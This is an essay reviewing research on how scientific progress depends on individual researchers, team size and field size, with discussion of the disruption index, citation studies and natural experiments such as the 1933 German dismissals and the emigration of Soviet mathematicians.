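Here *c*\* is the average number of citations that a paper's references have when the paper appears, and *c*∞ is the average number they have thirty years after their own publication. If these averages are 10 and 200, capacity is 0.95. About 15% of papers with a capacity above 0.9 became hits, meaning that they reached the top 5% by citations, compared with about 4% of papers with a capacity below 0.6.

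John Goodenough's 1955 theory of magnetism in certain metal oxides had fewer than 15 citations when experimenters took it up in the 1990s. A funder who judged research by its citations in 1990 would have passed over it. But a successful paper can also make the work it cites famous, so some prominent scientists may owe their reputations to the researchers who built on their work.

### What reference lists leave out

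MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, dismissed the evidence against Ortega as the result of faulty data and recommended suspending any policy based on it. They mainly objected that scientists don't cite everything they use. If a paper draws on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper and leave the ten uncredited. Reference lists also largely omit technicians and instrument makers, which matters because Ortega was writing about experimental science.

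Authors also cite works they haven't read. Hoerman and Nowicke found that the Coles had given the wrong page numbers for Ortega's passage and altered its text, and that later authors writing about citations as a measure of influence repeated such mistakes. Many had evidently copied the reference without opening the book, so their citations credited Ortega with influence that belonged to the Coles.

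Nintil replies that counting the missing citations might make science look even more unequal. Biologists constantly use PCR, a method for copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it, which is already among the most cited. This is a good answer for famous methods, but it doesn't account for the work of the technician whose name never appeared on a paper.

### Luck, fame and future laureates

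Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin suggested in 1976 that scientific advances might be largely due to chance. They called this the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, after the biblical book in which time and chance happen to everyone. Bornmann and colleagues rejected it because chance alone should produce no link between the impact of a paper and that of its references. But luck could still produce such a link if it makes someone famous and fame then attracts citations. The sociologist Robert Merton described this process and called it the Matthew effect.

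Some tests suggest that status has only a small effect on citations. Nintil describes a study in which Pierre Azoulay and colleagues looked at biologists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. The appointment couldn't have improved papers they had already published, so any extra citations to those papers probably reflected status. The gain averaged about one citation per paper and came mostly from papers published the year before the appointment. But these scientists were already prominent, so the study can't show how much of the citation gap between them and unknown colleagues is due to fame.

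The Coles had similar evidence from physics. Physicists who would win a Nobel Prize between 1961 and 1965 averaged 62 citations in the 1961 index, compared with 42 for those who had won in the previous five years and 5.5 for other scientists. The future winners were therefore influential before the prize could make them more famous.

Publishing early in a field also helps. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, found that the first papers in some research areas receive so many citations that an author may be cited more for being first than for writing the best paper. Good timing may therefore explain part of what looks like a founder's talent.

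In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) followed the careers of 545 Nobel laureates, nearly all the science winners up to 2016. They compared the more recent laureates with scientists who had started in the same field and year. In their first five years, future laureates published almost twice as many papers as the comparison group and produced top-1% papers at more than six times the rate. A large gap remained after they left out laureates who had published their prize-winning work in those years.

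This is some of the best evidence that exceptional scientists stand out early, but it comes from looking back at the careers of people who won. Funders have to choose before knowing who will win, and laureates are so rare that almost no one with an equally promising start becomes one.

The timing of success was also hard to predict. Apart from the prize-winning paper, a laureate's most influential work was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers, as it is for ordinary scientists. But influential papers tended to cluster in hot streaks. Laureates averaged nearly two streaks of about five years each, while a typical scientist has one lasting less than four years. A funder who has found the right person may therefore need to wait a long time.

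The physicist Donald Braben, whom Nintil quotes, estimated that the twentieth century had about 300 transformative researchers. He thought almost every serious researcher is at some time capable of a great discovery, but very few are ready to attempt one. If he is right, ranking people by their past papers would be a poor way to find those few.

### Would someone else have found it?

Even if a few people make most of the discoveries, others might have made the same ones soon afterwards. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time. Merton argued that such "multiples" are the rule. According to John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton thought that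 when only one person made a discovery, others would usually have made it if that person hadn't got there first.

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often separate teams make the same discovery, and estimates that this happens for about 2–3% of scientific papers. In structural biology, for instance, separate teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by somebody else, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. Clancy found that independent discovery was more common for ideas that people expected to be important, so the chance that somebody else would publish an abandoned breakthrough is probably higher than these figures imply.

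Newer methods find more simultaneous discoveries among breakthroughs. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed that the disruption index, which uses citations to score how far a paper displaces the work it built on, can hide these discoveries. If one of two papers reporting the same breakthrough cites the other, the citing paper's score can fall from the maximum to the minimum. The ten papers on which their measure and the index disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, though some of these were pairs by the same authors.

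Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for breakthrough papers that had displaced the same earlier work and concluded that breakthroughs normally come from more than one team. Their definition is loose enough to pair Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, even though Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) notes that several laboratories produced, at nearly the same time, the machine-learning designs that dominated the 2010s.

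Independent discoveries of the same thing show that one scientist can often replace another, but the replacement is seldom average. Newton and Leibniz, for example, both invented calculus. Even Gell-Mann, the Coles' example of someone hard to replace, could have been replaced. Yuval Ne'eman independently found the same scheme for classifying particles, and George Zweig independently proposed quarks. Both were then new to particle physics, and Ne'eman had come to it from a career in the Israeli army, so an elite group chosen by past record would probably have left them out.

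Even a replaceable scientist can make a discovery happen sooner. Li, Lin and Wu accept that funding and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and for an urgent problem the date may matter most. If the chance that somebody else will make a discovery is 3% a year, losing the person who would have made it means an average wait of about 33 years. If rivals are close enough to raise that chance to 50%, the wait is about two years. Adding capable people to the problem would raise the yearly chance and make the field less dependent on any one of them.

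## Team size, field size and new ideas

Adding people to a problem could also make their work less original. A large team may settle on safe projects, and a large field may publish so much that nobody notices a new idea. Researchers have looked for both effects in citation records. The studies of teams are better known, but the studies of fields are more relevant to deciding how many people to recruit, since a funder can divide a large field into small teams.

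### How the disruption index works

Most studies of team size and originality use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. It is based on the idea that later authors cite only the new paper if it replaces the work it built on, but tend to cite both if it extends that work.

To score a paper, one collects every later paper that cites either the paper itself or something in its reference list. The index is then

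*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The score is 1 if every later paper cites the paper without its references and −1 if every later paper cites it with them. Papers with positive scores count as disruptive, and those with negative scores as developmental or consolidating.

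Suppose that of 100 such later papers, 50 cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 30 cite only its references. The score is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3, so the new paper is fairly disruptive.

Now suppose the new paper had cited ten more works but was otherwise the same. Twenty of the fifty papers also cite one of the added works, so *F* falls to 30 and *B* rises to 40. Another 100 papers cite the added works but not the new paper, so *R* rises to 130. The score is now (30 − 40)/200 = −0.05, and the same paper counts as slightly consolidating. Much of the dispute over team size is about how often longer reference lists change scores in this way.

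### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans made the index famous with *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. In all three, larger teams got slightly more citations but lower disruption scores. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

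The effect could arise because original people prefer small teams, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained, so self-selection is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the same scientist may still choose a small team for an unusual idea and a large one for a routine project.

Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, whereas large teams built on recent successes. The small teams' papers took longer to attract attention. Wu and colleagues suggested that large teams need a steady flow of money and so have more to lose from a failure. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The main exceptions were engineering and computing, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the data didn't cover.

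In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the three researchers, advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which would fail. This advice concerns how research is organised, and could apply to either a large field or a small one. Funders may find it hard to follow. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from leading government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Cautious reviewers may have rejected unusual proposals, or applicants may have proposed safer work because they expected rejection.

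Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) questioned the index itself in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They pointed out that reference lists have grown, from an average of seven references per article in *Nature* in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Earlier researchers had contrasted Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scored 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scored −0.017. But the DNA paper had two authors and six references, while the genome paper had more than 200 authors and 452 references.

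Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for the length of the reference list and the number of citations, they found that team size had a tiny effect, which turned positive at eight or more authors. They also objected that Wu and colleagues had mostly ranked papers by percentile. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

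In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attributed the critics' result to counting citations for only five years. Small teams' papers gain recognition slowly, so a short window makes them look less disruptive than they eventually prove to be. They reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window, but the effect was negative when they counted citations for ten years or longer.

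Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle whether larger teams are less disruptive by running every reasonable version of the analysis, 320 in all, on about 108,000 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. In 69% of the versions, larger teams were less disruptive by a statistically significant margin. They then kept only the 60 versions that compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citation counts and followed papers for at least ten years. Larger teams were less disruptive in 58 of these.

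But even the largest estimate was less than 2% of a standard deviation per additional author. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was six times as large, at about 30% of a standard deviation. Part of that gap must be luck, because the average author had only about three papers in the sample. Even so, it suggests that a funder who wants disruptive papers should care more about whom to support than about whether they work in a pair or a group of seven.

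### The dispute of October 2026

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the original finding was backwards. They analysed about 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. Disruption scores fell steeply as the number of references rose to about 30, and changed little beyond that. Huang and Xie attributed this to the two effects in the example above. A longer reference list turns some papers that cite only the work into papers that cite both the work and its references, and it brings in many papers that cite only the references.

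To test the explanation, they deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as single-author papers. When they recalculated the index, the disadvantage of large teams became an advantage, with citations counted over two years, thirty years or without limit. This also answers the earlier point about short windows.

The test may correct too much, however. A solo author who cites ten works probably cites the ten that matter most. If a team cites thirty and a computer keeps ten at random, the team's most important predecessor has a one-in-three chance of remaining. If it is deleted, later papers that cite both it and the team's paper may appear to cite only the team's paper, which raises the score. Huang and Xie acknowledged that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and they presented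 the test as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of what causes disruption.

They also proposed a replacement, the one-reference disruption index. It compares a paper with a single reference *r* at a time:

*d*ᵣ = (*F*ᵣ − *B*ᵣ) / (*F*ᵣ + *B*ᵣ + *R*ᵣ)

*F*ᵣ counts later papers that cite the new paper but not *r*, *B*ᵣ counts those that cite both, and *R*ᵣ counts those that cite only *r*. The new paper's score is the average of *d*ᵣ over its references, so adding a reference no longer adds papers to any one comparison. On this index, average disruption rose with team size, from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. This increase with team size held in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

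Huang and Xie checked the new index against six lists of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize and Turing Award work. They measured how often each index ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one. Guessing would be right half the time. The new index was right in 94–98% of comparisons, depending on the list. The original was right in 79% for the Turing Award but only 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, which it mostly ranked below ordinary papers.

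Their other evidence was the size of prize-winning teams. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. But a few huge collaborations can produce a high average. Among 468 prize-winning papers, a single one with 500 authors would raise the average by about one author. A prize also doesn't show that a paper was disruptive, since committees sometimes reward work that confirms or completes an earlier idea.

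In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) centred their reply on this last point. Their main example was Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one quantum object. In 1995 one group first produced it in a gas of rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards Davis and colleagues produced it in sodium, with a condensate more than a hundred times larger. Their paper was part of the work behind the 2001 Nobel Prize, and it confirmed and extended the rubidium result instead of replacing it.

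The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits that history. The one-reference index gives it +0.61, because it averages the paper's scores against each of its references and weights them equally. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two little-cited papers on methods of trapping atoms.

Lin and colleagues showed that this follows from the formula. If a new paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the score for that pair can't be lower than 0.8, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the new paper. The score can be negative only if the reference has more than half as many citations as the new paper. Most papers cite a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones raise the average.

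Lin and colleagues then examined 511 Nobel-winning papers. The original index classed 107 of them, or 21%, as consolidating, but the one-reference index gave 106 of those 107 positive (disruptive) scores. The one-reference index distinguished Nobel papers from ordinary ones in 97% of comparisons, against 78% for the original. But the original reached 89% when they ignored the sign and used only each score's distance from zero, because Nobel papers are unusually common at both extremes. Part of the new index's success therefore comes from treating important consolidating papers as disruptive.

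The formula also suggests that heavily cited papers will tend to score well on the new index whether or not they displaced anything. Celebrated papers have many citations, and papers by larger teams receive somewhat more than those by small teams. Citation counts may therefore partly explain the new index's success with prize lists and its rise with team size. Huang and Xie found that the length of the reference list couldn't explain the success with prize lists, but that finding doesn't rule out an effect of citation counts.

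Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists in a sample of 9.4 million journal articles. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the most consolidating 5%, especially those with ten or more. They also found that the one-reference index rose with the length of the reference list, while the original index showed no consistent trend.

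This is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly consolidating work, but it doesn't show that they produce less disruptive work, since they could produce more of both. Huang and Xie also found that the original index fell steeply as reference lists grew, while Lin and colleagues saw no such pattern. The two groups used different samples, and Huang and Xie found most of the fall among papers with fewer than 30 references, which include many solo papers.

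Lin and Wu (2023) measured new ideas without the index in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*. They searched the titles of 88 million papers for the first appearance of each scientific concept. Papers with two authors were the most likely to introduce a concept, and the likelihood fell as teams grew. However, the overall correlation with team size was only −0.002. The papers also went back to 1800, and early papers had fewer authors and more concepts left to name.

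Researchers haven't settled whether larger teams are on average more or less disruptive, and nobody has shown that adding an author changes how disruptive a project is. More prize lists won't settle this, because they show which papers were important, not whether those papers replaced or extended earlier work. A better test would use papers that specialists had sorted into those two kinds without looking at citations.

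For someone who wants a breakthrough of either kind, the answer may matter less than these papers' titles suggest. The sodium experiment was a major advance but had a negative score, as did about a fifth of the Nobel-winning papers. The careful comparisons also found small effects, which give little reason to forbid large teams or to insist on them.

### When a field publishes 100,000 papers a year

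A field can produce more papers than anyone can read even if all its teams are small and all its scientists are capable. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that this slows the field down. Overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors present even original ideas as additions to famous ones. New ideas also compete with one another, and none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

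Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured field size by the number of papers published in a subject each year. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes.

| Papers published in the field each year | Share of new papers with a positive disruption score | Share of new papers in the top 5% for disruption across all fields |
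|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's fifty most-cited papers and correlated the ranking with the next year's. The correlation rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Papers that reached the top 0.1% by citations in a small field typically took nine years to do so, while papers in the largest fields got there in less than a year or not at all.

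Random variation in citation counts probably explains some of this. A paper that averages ten citations a year will often get seven or thirteen by chance, which is enough to reorder the leading papers in a small field, while one that averages 1,000 will usually get within a few percent of that. Rankings would therefore be steadier in large fields than in small ones even if readers in both were equally open to new ideas.

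The disruption scores have the problems that Petersen and colleagues described. The number of highly disruptive papers can also rise even as their share falls. Chu and Evans estimate that a field with 1,000 papers a year produces about 88 highly disruptive ones, a field with 10,000 produces 360, and a field with 100,000 produces 600. The last tenfold increase in papers adds only two thirds more highly disruptive ones.

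Age is another possible explanation, since fields tend to grow as they mature and their central papers may become settled for good reasons. Chu and Evans accepted in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they couldn't rule this out directly. When they compared each field with itself over time and adjusted for the year, a tenfold increase in size raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of nearly 0.25, so the adjustment removes over half of the apparent effect.

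In electrical engineering, when the field had ten times as many papers, a given author's citation was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1% of papers. This suggests that growth slightly changes what experienced researchers cite, and does not merely bring in weaker scientists who cite what everyone else cites.

Chu and Evans also recognised that a field can advance while its most-cited paper stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way of measuring protein. It had ranked first every year since 1982. The field kept advancing during that time, but biologists still cited the paper because they still used the method. Some of the turnover may also occur in specialties much smaller than the subjects in the data.

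Later simulations give mixed support. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) presents a model in which very rapid growth in the number of papers is enough by itself to produce stagnation. In *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), simulated scientists could read only 120 papers and cite 40. As the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, citations became more unequal, as Chu and Evans would expect, and reflected quality less reliably. But turnover among cited papers increased by about 26%, so the canon did not become fixed. Either result is possible in such models, depending on how scientists choose what to read.

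### More researchers for each step

Economists have approached the same question by comparing the number of researchers with the progress they make. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate was roughly constant, research productivity, as the equation defines it, had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. They found similar declines across other industries, products and firms.

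These figures depend on measuring progress as a percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, asked why that should be the benchmark. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so the last doubling added about half a million times as many transistors as the first, with 18 times as many researchers. Percentages make sense for economic growth, which is what Bloom and colleagues wanted to explain. For a problem with a definite end, such as finding a vaccine, neither the percentage increase nor the absolute increase shows how much closer each researcher brings the solution.

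Selection may account for part of the decline. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argued that as research expanded, it drew in people with less aptitude for the work, so the average ability of researchers fell substantially. They inferred this from a model of who chooses a research career and from data on earnings, which are an imperfect guide to scientific ability. If they are right, ideas have become harder to find by less than the raw numbers indicate.

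Newcomers can add to a field's total output even if they lower the average. Imagine 100 researchers who each produce ten useful results, joined by 900 who each produce one. Average output falls from 10 to 1.9, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,900. The expansion does harm only if the newcomers take so much time or money from the original 100 that the original group's output falls by more than the newcomers add. It may also be a poor use of money if the same salaries could have paid for better equipment.

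Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, questioned whether ideas had declined. They found that American firms had been getting more patents for each unit of research effort. Firms that patented more grew more productive, and that link had stayed fairly steady over four decades. The growth that patents couldn't account for had fallen. This weakens the case that research has become less productive, although firms may have learned to patent smaller ideas.

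The evidence from Moore's law suggests that later steps needed more people than earlier ones, perhaps because the easy steps came first. Even taken at face value, it doesn't favour small fields, because a chip industry that had kept its research staff at the level of the early 1970s would presumably have progressed more slowly.

### A field of a few hundred people

The stagnating fields in Chu and Evans's study were very large. A field of 300 researchers who each publish two papers a year produces 600 papers annually, fewer than the smallest field in the table. In a field of 1,000 papers, about half the new papers had positive disruption scores, and the set of leading papers changed readily. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that growth had already made AI safety conformist when it had a few hundred people, although a field can become conformist for reasons other than the number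 of papers.

With 10,000 researchers publishing at the same rate, a field would produce 20,000 papers a year, well within the range where Chu and Evans found slower turnover. Anyone who wants a field that large has reason to plan how researchers will notice unusual work. Chu and Evans suggested, for example, that journals reserve space for it.

A small field can also lie within a large one. Web of Science, the database they used, places all of artificial intelligence in a few broad subjects. A specialist in a new branch may have only a few hundred colleagues but still have to compete for readers and reviewers with a huge neighbouring literature. Keeping the branch small would not reduce that competition.

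Bloom and colleagues' results don't set an upper limit either, because they describe average output per researcher. Each recruit could lower that average and still bring the solution nearer, so a funder deciding whether to support the 301st person needs to know what that person would add, allowing for any time they would take from others.

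## When scientists suddenly died, were expelled or arrived

Deaths, purges and the collapse of a government have provided natural experiments on what individual researchers add to a field. Citation records are no substitute, because scientists choose whom they work with. A biologist with eminent collaborators may publish a lot because of their help, or may have attracted them by already being good. A promising field also attracts able people, and might have produced good papers without some of them. But when a collaborator dies of a heart attack, the survivor's ability and the field's promise stay the same, so if the survivor then publishes less, the loss is probably the reason.

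Since most scientists eventually publish less as they age, economists compare the survivors with similar scientists who lost nobody. Suppose the survivors' output falls by 10% in the years after a death, while the comparison group's output falls by 4%. The estimated effect of the death is then a fall of about 6%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' output would have changed at the same rate if nobody had died. Researchers can only check whether it did so before the death.

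### The loss of staff and the loss of buildings

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and the "politically unreliable" from the German civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those who lost their posts, and several of the refugees later worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

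*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared these dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. A 10% loss of scientific staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the damage persisted. A 10% loss of buildings and facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the staff loss would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile, and the loss of buildings and facilities would move it to about the 48th.

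It doesn't follow that a funder should always spend on people before equipment. Ten percent of the staff and ten percent of the buildings don't cost the same, and a chemistry department in the 1930s needed much less equipment than a particle physics laboratory does now. Buildings are also easier to replace, because a government can build a new laboratory in a few years but can't produce another scientist like von Neumann on demand.

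Departments that lost star scientists suffered much larger falls in output. Waldinger argues that this is because stars are essential for attracting other successful scientists, so a department that lost one also lost the people who would have come later. The finding gives some support to the Newton hypothesis, but the comparison is between departments. A chemist who would have followed a star to Göttingen may have done equally good work in Munich, in which case German chemistry lost less than Göttingen did.

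### Colleagues and co-authors

In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) found that neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues a department lost to dismissal had a detectable effect on the output of the scientists who stayed. He used records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at Germany's 33 universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

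Losing a co-author did reduce a scientist's output, by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry when both were of average quality. (Mathematicians wrote together too rarely to test.) The effect came entirely from pairs who had published together in the four years before the dismissal. Part of the fall must be the papers they would have written together. But scientists who lost a very good co-author also published less of their other work, so they seem to have lost some help with that too.

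Together, the two studies suggest that departments declined because they lost the work of the people they dismissed and then failed to recruit equally good replacements. The colleagues who remained carried on much as before. This weakens one argument for elite groups, that excellent people make each other better simply by working in the same building. A group of twenty working on one problem may be different, since its members are probably more like co-authors than like colleagues in a chemistry department.

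### Collaborators of stars who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. Their average age was 57, and none was older than 67. The study followed their co-authors at American medical schools, about 47 for each scientist, and compared them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive.

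After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. Across 47 co-authors, that loss adds up to the output of two to four typical ones, on top of the work the star would have done.

Stars might help their co-authors by giving them ideas, or by getting them grants and the goodwill of editors. If the help came through contacts, co-authors whose star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should have suffered most. They did no worse than the others, and neither did the star's former trainees. The losses were larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for those whose star was heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

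### Outsiders who moved in

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 star life scientists between 1975 and 2003, about half of them after a long illness. The study followed whole subfields, not just the stars' co-authors.

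They built a subfield around each paper that a deceased star had published as senior author in the last five years of life. An algorithm found other papers on the same topic from their keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or authors' names. This produced 3,076 subfields, typically with about 60 papers each at the time of the death. The researchers compared them with about 31,000 subfields built the same way around papers by living stars, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

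After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, collaborators would therefore write about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else would write about 97 instead of 89. The total would be about 105, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

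The additional papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from scientists who had hardly worked in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but drew on newer research and on work from outside it. Their papers didn't score especially high on the disruption index, so they seem to have added new approaches without replacing the old ones.

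Both sets of findings can be true because they describe different people. The stars' collaborators lost a source of ideas, while scientists who had stayed out of the subfield found it easier to enter. A study that followed only the collaborators would have missed these newcomers.

### Gatekeeping without a gatekeeper

The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the more heavily cited stars died, but by only about 4% after the others died, an increase that could easily be chance.

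The star's former collaborators may sometimes have kept other researchers out of a subfield. Among subfields that lost one of the most cited stars, non-collaborators published about 14% more when few or none of the collaborators had recently served on grant panels, but no more than before when more of them had. Entry also appeared weaker where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly wrote papers with each other, though these differences were within the margin of error. These comparisons are all weaker evidence than the main result, because close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

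In the dispute about alignment, defenders of growth suggested that newcomers had proposed few new research agendas because they deferred to senior researchers. In the life sciences, such deference seems to have kept good work out of some subfields even when nobody enforced it. An elite group could therefore do excellent work and still discourage others from trying something different.

However, the newcomers didn't publish more papers overall. They wrote more in the dead star's subfield and less elsewhere, and nobody knows how good the work they gave up would have been. The gains were also largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, so we can learn little from them about whether the star had been good for the subfield twenty years earlier.

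Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded in a working paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they declined to draw policy conclusions in the published article. They noted that gatekeeping may help a new field, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work. The chance to lead a field may also encourage people to take the risk of founding one.

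### Soviet mathematicians in America

The Soviet Union long kept its mathematicians apart from those in the West by opening their letters and restricting their travel. After a 1936 campaign against the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, whose accusers said he saved his best results for foreign journals, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

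When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used this migration to study what happens when a field suddenly gains very able people. The émigrés had published an average of 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with seven for the Americans. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so American mathematicians hadn't chosen their subjects with Soviet competition or help in mind. This let Borjas and Doran compare Americans in fields where the Soviets were strong with those in fields where the Soviets were weak.

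The newcomers brought valuable ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

Even so, Americans in the Soviet-dominated fields published less after 1992. An American whose mix of fields exactly matched the Soviet one would have published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American published 6.8. Few people had nearly that much overlap. On a scale where an exact match is 1, the average among Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

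The losses were concentrated among the quarter of American mathematicians whose work most resembled Soviet mathematics. Judging by their earlier careers, they would have published 5,062 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published 4,015. The 336 émigrés, who were outstanding mathematicians, added 371 papers a year. Together, all mathematicians in America published 9,245 papers a year, compared with a prediction of 9,482. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the émigrés' arrival had no clear effect on the total.

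Borjas and Doran's main explanation is that the number of jobs barely changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank slightly. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help settle Soviet mathematicians in American departments, but all of them refused.

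But jobs can't be the whole explanation, because if each émigré had taken the place of one average American, the Americans would have lost only about 130 papers a year. Borjas and Doran also point to competition for journal space and for the attention of leading mathematicians. Something else may also have changed at the same time. The quarter of Americans whose work least resembled Soviet work published 39% more than predicted from their earlier careers, so the predictions were unreliable even for people the newcomers barely affected.

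Paper counts are also weak evidence of breakthroughs. The most exposed quarter published about 18% fewer papers in the top 10% by citations and 15% fewer in the top 5%. The fall in top 1% papers was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The émigrés' own best papers made up for some, and possibly all, of these losses, so American mathematics as a whole had no clear gain or loss in highly cited papers.

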